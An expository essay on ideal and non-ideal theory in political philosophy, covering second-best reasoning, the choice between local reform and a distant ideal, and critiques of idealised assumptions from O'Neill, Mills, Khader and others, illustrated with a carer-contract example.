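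Economists disagree about what to do when nobody can work out whether a step towards the ideal would make things better. Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that, under quite general assumptions, governments should then meet the ideal conditions wherever they can, but Lipsey disputes this. *Second‐Best Theory* (2017) recounts how economists also used second-best reasoning in the cost–benefit analysis of public programmes, which lets them estimate a project's effect in the imperfect economy where it will happen.

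### What the theorem shows about justice

Net benefit does not depend on who gains and who loses. Under the untaxed monopoly, the owner makes a profit of 1,600 while people downstream suffer 1,600 of harm. With both reforms, the profit disappears and the government collects 1,600 in tax, which it could use to compensate the people downstream. Net benefit is the same in both cases, but most people would think the second arrangement more just. So to apply the theorem to justice, we have to replace net benefit with some measure of what makes a society just.

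Coming closer to an ideal doesn't always make things better. Robert Goodin illustrated this informally in 1995 with an example about cars. If your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce but the dealer has none, you may prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which matches the ideal in no respect, to a new silver Ford, which matches it in two out of three. The same can be true of societies. If everyone in the ideal society complied with its rules, it would have no institutions for compensating victims of injustice. As Barrett points out, abolishing such institutions in our own society would make it more like the ideal but less just.

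But few people think that colour and age are what make a car worth having. Goodin granted that these problems arise mainly when we describe societies by surface features, such as a market economy or open borders, rather than by the values behind them. Replying to Wiens, Schwarz similarly suggests that if we describe societies by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, it is plausible that the best society we can achieve is also the closest to the ideal. In the polluted river example, each single reform brings the market closer to the ideal if we count features, but takes it further away if we measure net benefit.

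This saves the idea of approaching the ideal, but it gives reformers little help. If one society has more freedom and another has more equality, we can't tell which is closer to the ideal until we decide how much each value counts. Once we have decided, we can compare the two societies directly, as Sen said.

In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2019) argues that the theorem also applies to principles about how to balance such values. In his model, the value of a society is e × f × s, where e, f and s are its levels of equality, freedom and security, and the limits on achieving all three are f + e²s² = 1. If something upsets the ideal balance between freedom and security, the best remaining society also departs from the ideal balance between freedom and equality. But in this model both balances are given by the same equation, f = 2e²s², so upsetting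 one always upsets the other. So the example doesn't show that anyone should give up a balance they could have kept.

A different limit does show this. Let the possible societies satisfy e² + f² + s² = 3, so that the best one has a level of 1 for each value. Now suppose freedom has to be twice as high as security. The government can still keep equality level with freedom, as in the ideal, but the society's overall value is then at most 0.77. It can reach 0.80 if the government lets equality fall below freedom. So Wiens's general claim holds even though the original example doesn't illustrate it, at least if we can measure and combine values as the model assumes.

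Wiens also thinks that critics of Rawls have misapplied Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. Goodin wrote in 2012 that if any condition presupposed by ideal theory is missing, we may have to change its prescriptions throughout. According to Wiens, this confuses what a theorist assumes with what she derives. The theorem is about derived conditions, such as the condition that a product's price should equal its full cost. The untaxed monopolist in the example meets this condition by charging 60, the full cost, even though economists usually derive it by assuming no monopolies and no pollution.

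The theorem therefore applies to Rawls's theory if a society will leave one of his principles unsatisfied, but not merely because real people break rules that he assumed everyone would follow. For example, a society that won't give everyone equal basic liberties can't take for granted that it should still arrange its economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off.

The theorem is therefore compatible with aiming at an ideal that a society can fully achieve. But it undermines a common reply to pessimists, that we should get as close to the ideal as we can even if we will never reach it. Wiens says that to defend this advice, a theorist would have to show that trying to approach the ideal will probably lead to a better society than the alternatives would. That requires knowledge of causes, which a description of perfect justice doesn't provide.

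### A sure gain or a distant ideal

Gerald Gaus described the practical difficulty in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). We know most about societies that resemble our own, which he called our neighbourhood. If the ideal lies outside it, we may have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain attempt to reach the ideal. Following Simmons's advice to head for the highest peak would then mean giving up the more certain improvement.

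Suppose a society scores 50 out of 100 for justice, and a local reform would raise it to 60 for the next century. It could instead spend fifty years at 45 preparing for the ideal, then spend the next fifty at 100 if the plan succeeded or at 40 if it failed. Pursuing the ideal would give a higher expected average score over the century only if the plan had more than about a 58% chance of success.

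The plan can succeed only if three judgements are right: which institutions are ideal, whether people can establish them, and which steps lead there. If each judgement has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the plan has a 51% chance of succeeding, and the local reform is better.

Even 80% may be too high. Three followers of Rawls could accept all his principles and still disagree about whether these call for free markets, a welfare state or socialism, and so about whether nationalising hospitals is a step forwards or backwards. Barrett cites research in which even the most talented forecasters did little better than chance on political and social questions more than about ten years ahead. The ideal may also change while a society is moving towards it, because new technology or a different climate can change which institutions work best.

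The longer the ideal lasts, the more the figures favour it. Over five hundred years, the plan needs only a 36% chance of success. But this assumes that a society that chose the local reform would stay at 60 for all five centuries, although it would have plenty of time to improve further. Averaging over centuries also hides a moral question, since the people who go without the local reform won't be alive to enjoy the ideal.

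Barrett recommends choosing reforms partly for what we can learn from them and how easily we can reverse them. A law might expire after ten years unless parliament renews it, or different regions might try different policies. Some of those policies will turn out to be unjust, so a society that experiments can't be ideal. Doctors face a similar choice in a pandemic if one of several new drugs would end it but nobody knows which. Giving everyone the right drug immediately would be ideal, but running trials first is usually better.

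This partly answers Simmons, because it takes the long run seriously without requiring anyone to know what the ideal society looks like. But it carries some risk because, as Barrett acknowledges, people can also use knowledge and flexibility to make a society worse. There is good reason, for example, to make free speech hard to abolish, even though this makes a constitution less flexible.

### Is perfect justice worth understanding anyway?

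The objections so far are about whether ideal theory helps reformers, but some of its defenders don't think it has to. In 2003, G. A. Cohen argued that political philosophers should ask "not what we should do but what we should think", whether or not the answer changes anything in practice. David Estlund, who defends a similar view in *Utopophobia* (2020), thinks justice is worth understanding because it is important. He also denies that we must lower the standard of justice to suit people's faults. If people are too selfish to live justly, we may have reason to expect injustice, but their behaviour is still unjust.

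Estlund's point about selfishness is persuasive, because a theory that called a society just whenever its members were unwilling to do better would be of little use even to reformers. But the defence as a whole gives up Rawls's claim that if ideal theory is worth studying, it must be because it is essential for dealing with injustice. Cohen and Estlund could be right about the value of understanding justice even if Rawls was wrong to say that reformers must start with the ideal.

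Supporters of this defence also point out that nobody criticises mathematicians for failing to promote justice. The comparison is limited, because mathematicians can prove their results, while a description of perfect justice rests on moral judgements, many of which come from experience of unjust societies. Barrett adds that truths about actual injustice are no less worth knowing and are more useful. Valuing truth is therefore no reason to study perfect justice rather than discrimination or poverty.

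Barrett sides with the critics of ideal theory but still wants some philosophers to continue with it. It is hard to predict which research will be useful, and philosophers who want to change the world may have biases that those who only want to understand it can help correct. On this view, ideal theory has no priority, but it can still suggest a reform that nobody had considered or help people notice an injustice they had taken for granted.

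McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”*, propose abandoning the two categories. The proposal has some merit, because "ideal theory" can mean either a description of perfect justice or any theory that assumes full compliance, and the two call for different objections. Full compliance may be a reasonable assumption when describing perfect justice, but a government choosing a goal for the next fifty years has to expect that some people will break the law.

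## Whose circumstances do idealised theories leave out?

Besides assuming full compliance, which concerns how people behave, theorists of justice make assumptions about what people are like. Critics have asked whom these assumptions describe. A theory that assumes everyone is healthy, self-supporting and free to bargain may fit some of its readers quite well, but it leaves out people who need daily care and people who provide it. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a theory, and so about how to repair it.

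### Abstract people and idealised people

O'Neill thought that people who complain that moral philosophy is too abstract are usually objecting to its false assumptions about people. In a 1989 paper, reprinted in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015), she pointed out that even the most detailed description leaves something out, and that lawyers and accountants are well paid for reasoning abstractly. A theorist who doesn't mention people's sex or nationality has said nothing false about anyone, so her conclusions can apply to everybody. But if she credits people with something they lack, her conclusions apply only to those who do have it.

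Favara's *Abstraction and Idealization* describes two ways to idealise people. A theorist can invent a quality that nobody has, such as perfect rationality, or take a quality that some people have and ascribe it to everyone. The second is harder to notice because the theorist can point to real examples. Many adults, for instance, manage without daily help for years. If a theory treats this as the standard for all adults, someone who needs help getting dressed seems to fall short of it, when in fact the theory doesn't describe him. O'Neill accepted that physicists may need frictionless motion in their explanations, but she objected to working out what people ought to do from false premises about them.

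O'Neill thought Rawls had idealised people while appearing only to abstract. The "veil of ignorance" in his original position hides people's own identities and desires from them, which doesn't seem to add anything false. But people who wanted nothing would have no basis for choosing principles, so Rawls lets them know that they want certain "primary goods", such as income and liberties. People who cared about nobody else would have no reason to think beyond their own lifetimes, so he makes them heads of families who care at least about their immediate descendants. He still hides most other ways in which people's desires involve one another, including altruism and envy. O'Neill argued that an ideal of what people are like had guided his choice of what to hide and what to reveal.

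### A contract between a man and his carer

An invented example shows how this kind of idealisation can lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose a theorist holds that an agreement between two adults of sound mind is fair if both understand the terms and accept them, because either could have refused. A man of eighty relies on a carer to wash him, cook for him and inject his insulin. She asks him to double her fee. He understands the terms and signs, so according to the theory the agreement is fair. But if he had refused and she had left, nobody would have given him his insulin the next day.

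The carer may have the same problem. Suppose she works for an agency, which cuts her pay the following month. She could find another job within a week, but she won't leave him without insulin, so she accepts the cut. Both of them have consented to something they couldn't refuse in the way the theorist supposed.

O'Neill's diagnosis fits this case well. The principle that a fair agreement is one both sides could have refused is abstract, since it mentions neither care nor independence, and it gives a sensible answer once we add the facts. The mistake is the further premise that adults of sound mind can always refuse. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), O'Neill wrote about justice for "impoverished providers", and in the 1993 version she used poor women in vulnerable economies as a test case for theories of justice. She blamed fictitious premises, including idealised ideas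 of independence, and thought the same abstract principle could require different treatment for people in different circumstances. For example, a law based on the refusal principle might let people cancel a care contract within a month but hold them to a contract for a car.

An idealised picture can do more harm when officials treat it as a goal. In *How is Feminist Philosophy Nonideal Theory?*, Khader mentions the proposal to make women financially independent by cutting welfare. Its supporters had not considered what jobs were available to low-income women with children.

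Khader also sets out the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay's criticism of Rawls, who described citizens as cooperating fully over a whole lifetime. Everyone depends on others in childhood, and many do again later, so Kittay thinks getting and giving care is one of the main reasons people need a society. Rawls counted income as a primary good, but not care. Suppose two people each earn £24,000 a year for a forty-hour week, and one of them also spends thirty hours a week looking after a disabled brother. Their incomes are equal, but if unpaid work is included, the carer earns about £6.60 an hour and the other person about £11.50. In Rawls's scheme, the carer's disadvantage can appear only as a lack of income or of the social basis for self-respect, and neither describes it well.

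Kittay suggests adding care to the list of primary goods but thinks this would be a limited remedy. If one person has less money and another has less help, we need some way to decide which is worse off before we can apply Rawls's principle about inequalities.

### Mills on who does the theorising

In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology*, the philosopher Charles Mills (2005) applied O'Neill's distinction to race and class as well as gender. According to Mills, ideal theorists typically describe people as equal, unattached individuals with unrealistic abilities, who see their society clearly and obey its rules. They describe families and other institutions as they ought to work, and say little or nothing about slavery, conquest or the subordination of women.

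Mills's main example was Rawls. Khader explains that, according to Mills, Rawls's central problem was how people with different beliefs about how to live can cooperate, which he took from 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War. Mills thought liberals should start instead from 1492 and the white supremacy that followed, which treated some people as less than persons. A theorist who starts from 1648 asks how citizens can tolerate one another and may overlook the question of who was allowed to be a citizen.

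Mills concluded that ideal theory is partly an ideology, a set of ideas that "reflect, and contribute to perpetuating, illicit group privilege". This is a claim about both where the ideas come from and what they do. He also claims that the ideas are mistaken, and each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

We can test the claim about error without knowing anything about the theorist, because Rawls's measure of income leaves out thirty hours of unpaid care a week regardless of who devised it or why.

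Mills argues that ideal theory reflects the experience of middle- and upper-class white men, who are greatly over-represented among professional philosophers. Kittay explains the neglect of care in a similar way, since it is easy to think of yourself as independent while somebody else is minding your children. These explanations are plausible, but they could be false even if the theories are wrong. D'Alembert left viscosity out of his calculation and got the wrong answer, but his social position wasn't the cause. A theory could also reflect its author's privilege and still be correct. The explanations are mainly useful for suggesting where to look for errors. If most theorists have had similar lives, they may agree because they have all left out the same thing, as a hundred students might if they all ignored air resistance.

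The claim that ideal theory helps to perpetuate oppression is the hardest to support. Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, points out that philosophers may also be unusually fond of classical music. People from certain social classes may be more likely both to enjoy it and to become philosophers, but that wouldn't show that their taste in music keeps anybody poor. The profession may likewise attract people who prefer ideal theory and don't care to study oppression, without either habit causing the other. He also notes that few people read academic papers. Stahl (2022) locates the problem in the role that ideal theorists' concepts play in wider political discourse. If that is right, the evidence has to come from speeches, court judgments and newspapers as well as from the theories.

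### Households on a grid

Mills relied on O'Neill's distinction to separate good simplifications from bad ones. Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, replies that the distinction can't do this, because useful models of injustice idealise too.

Hancox-Li cites Thomas Schelling's 1971 study of segregation. In the best-known version of his model, households of two colours live on a grid with some empty squares. Suppose a household moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours are its own colour. A blue household with three blue neighbours out of eight will stay. But if one of the three leaves, only two of its seven remaining neighbours are blue, so it moves too, which may cause others to move. Moves like these tend to sort the grid into large areas of a single colour, even though every household would have been content in a mixed area. In 2012 Ryan Muldoon,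 Tony Smith and Michael Weisberg found that segregation can develop even when households prefer to be in the minority, as long as they care about the wider area.

Schelling's households can move wherever there is room. No landlord turns them away, no bank refuses them a mortgage, and neither colour is richer than the other. These assumptions are false of most segregated cities, and they leave out the kinds of oppression that Mills wanted theorists to study. Yet opponents of segregation can learn from the model that neighbourhoods may stay divided even after discrimination ends.

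Hancox-Li also discusses a model by Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor in which people work together, bargain over the rewards and repeat whatever has paid off before. When the population has a majority and a minority, majority players come to demand more from minority players, who then prefer to work with one another or not to collaborate at all. This matches evidence that women in several academic fields prefer to work with women. Models of this kind can favour a majority in part because minority players deal with the other group more often than majority players do. If 90 majority players and 10 minority players meet at random, about 91% of a minority player's meetings are with the majority, but only about 10% of a majority player's are with the minority. Minority players therefore have more chances to learn to settle for less.

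The players learn only from earlier rounds of the game, whereas real women have learned about gender at home and at school before they become researchers. Hancox-Li finds it hard to say whether Bruner and O'Connor have merely left childhood out or have falsely assumed that it teaches nothing. The same difficulty arises when a student writes that a ball's acceleration equals *g* without mentioning air. If leaving out a real cause always counts as a falsehood, every model in social science idealises. If the answer depends on the model's purpose, nobody can condemn a model as idealised without first asking what it is for.

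The distinction is still useful in clear cases, such as the plainly false premise that any adult can refuse a contract. But Schelling's premises are false too, so falsehood alone can't be what is wrong with the theory of contract. Hancox-Li agrees with Mills that theorists should pay more attention to oppression by race, class and gender, and gives three reasons that don't depend on the distinction. Anyone can also see without it that oppression has large effects on people's lives, so for most purposes leaving oppression out isn't a negligible error.

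### From the model to the world

Schelling's grid can't show that American cities became segregated because their residents had mild preferences about neighbours, since it leaves out the landlords and banks that might have been responsible instead. Táíwò calls the step from a model to such a conclusion a model-to-world inference, and thinks that critics of ideal theory should direct their objections at bad inferences of this kind. Rawls may have failed to theorise adequately about race, but the absence of race from his model doesn't imply that it is unimportant for justice.

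Táíwò draws a comparison with a lattice gas, a computer model of fluid flow in which particles move along a hexagonal grid. Real molecules don't move like this, and engineers who use the model to predict how a fluid will flow don't conclude that they do. The inferences we can safely draw from a model depend on whether somebody built it to describe a system, predict its behaviour, guide action, or work out what we should aim for.

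Táíwò also gives a political example, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's proposal that African states replace party competition with decisions by consensus, a practice Wiredu found in Ashanti traditions. Wiredu recommended it for the whole continent without examining, for instance, the history of Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. Táíwò counts this as ideal theory, yet Wiredu was responding to the damage done by colonial rule. Táíwò says that explicit appeals to ethnicity have driven domination and conflict in Nigeria, so a theory that doesn't mention ethnic groups might even serve the smaller groups there.

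Wiredu is a good counterexample to the claim that ideal theory always reflects the position of the powerful. The comparison with the lattice gas helps Rawls less, because engineers can check that model's predictions against real fluids, whereas readers of a theory of justice may need more help from the theorist than a warning not to read too much into her omissions.

### Which truths to include

Favara thinks abstraction and idealisation are logically different. An abstraction, such as the claim that people have limited powers of reasoning, is true however much it leaves out, whereas an idealisation, such as the claim that they are perfectly rational, is false. But this difference doesn't tell a theorist which description to use, because there are endlessly many true ones, and some, such as the average height of adults, have no place in a theory of justice.

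The care contract supports Favara here. "Two adults of sound mind read the terms and signed" is true, and anyone who judges the contract from that sentence alone will probably call it fair. Favara would call the description unsuitable for its purpose, not false. A false premise may still suit a purpose other than giving advice. Favara cites Zofia Stemplowska's suggestion that we can find out how far our idea of justice depends on human nature by imagining that human nature were easier to change.

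Favara's test improves on asking only whether a description is true, but it doesn't settle the hardest choice. Rawls could have agreed that his description should suit his purpose and still not noticed that it left out care.

Khader describes how theorists come to miss such things. She argues that we can idealise something without inventing anything, by emphasising some of its features over others. A son may idealise his mother by dwelling on her devotion to him and forgetting that she loves other people too. Theorists do something similar when they emphasise the features of life that are most obvious to dominant groups, or that those groups have an interest in emphasising. Khader calls this oppressive salience idealisation, and thinks it often begins when a theorist decides which problem to solve.

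Philosophers have often presented a man who earns a wage and looks after nobody as a person in the abstract, though earning a wage is no more abstract than feeding a child. Adding detail about him doesn't necessarily bring in the people left out, since a theorist could describe his whole day without mentioning who cooked his meals.

Khader also disagrees with Mills's view that idealisation itself makes real injustice seem like a small deviation. The Marxist ideal of a classless society, for example, makes existing societies look very unjust. She thinks Rawls and many of his followers went wrong by assuming that their own society was already close to the ideal.

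People may find it hard to agree when an emphasis is undue. Khader assumes that oppression is wrong, and answers the charge of circularity by noting that other moral theorists also start from assumptions about value. This is a fair reply, but people who agree that oppression is wrong still disagree about which arrangements are oppressive. Kong (2017), in *“Non-Idealizing Abstraction” as Ideology*, raises a related doubt about Mills, arguing that power influences judgements about whose experiences and interests matter. For example, a theorist who tried to include women but consulted only well-paid lawyers might still leave out the women who look after the lawyers' children.

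### Two people go for a walk

The debate has recently spread to social ontology, the study of what groups and institutions are. Social ontologists usually aim to describe society rather than to say how it should be, but Brännmark (2025) argues in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* that their simplifications could make unjust institutions look natural or harmless.

Margaret Gilbert starts her study of social groups with two people who go for a walk together, and Michael Bratman's examples include singing a duet and painting a house. Brännmark identifies four habits in such work, each a matter of degree. Theorists write as though their own social position did not influence them, treat people as self-contained units, consider situations apart from their history and surroundings, and explain social arrangements by showing how people could have come to agree on them.

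The examples may also describe society poorly. As the philosopher Scott Shapiro has pointed out, neither of two people painting a house has authority over the other. Someone who modelled all joint work on the house-painters might describe a cleaner and her employer as two people pursuing a shared project, and miss that the employer can dismiss the cleaner.

Brännmark does not use O'Neill's distinction, partly because omissions can also distort. If we describe how people make decisions but leave out their biases, they will seem too rational even though we have added nothing false. Following Cartwright, he adds that we can ask how closely an idealised model approximates the real thing because the model is still a complete picture, whereas a description with parts missing may not give even a rough idea of how the whole works.

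Though Brännmark admits that it would be difficult to trace the effects of social ontology on what the public believes, he argues that if theorists can see a plausible way for their work to do harm, they shouldn't dismiss the possibility without thinking about it. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the risk is, and the alternative may have drawbacks too. Táíwò asks whether it would help black children to spend money proving that discrimination in kindergartens is slightly worse in Tulsa than in Kansas City, when the same system harms them in both. Brännmark wants the balance to shift towards non-ideal theory, but he doesn't ask anyone to abandon ideal theory. That is easier to defend than a ban, given how little we know about ideal theory's effects.

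### How to repair the theory of contract

These philosophers would revise the theory of contract in different ways. O'Neill would delete the premise that adults can always refuse and keep the principle that a fair agreement is one both sides could have refused. On Hancox-Li's view, the premise could stay if it served a purpose. A model of two independent people bargaining might show what the carer would charge if neither were under pressure, and a court could compare that figure with the fee the old man accepted. Táíwò would want the theorist to warn readers not to infer from this model that a real care contract is fair. Favara would ask the theorist to decide first whether she was advising a court or analysing the idea of consent, since the two may need different premises.

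Mills and Khader would change more. Mills would add the history of who has had to do such work and on what terms. If he is right about the cause of the omission, having more theorists who have done the work themselves would also help. Khader would have the theorist reconsider the problem. The question might become how a society should share the work of looking after people who can't look after themselves, rather than when an agreement between two adults is fair.

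A theorist could make most of these changes together, but some take much more work than others. Deleting a premise is easy and is enough to show that the old man had no real choice on Friday, but it doesn't explain why only one person was available to give him his insulin.
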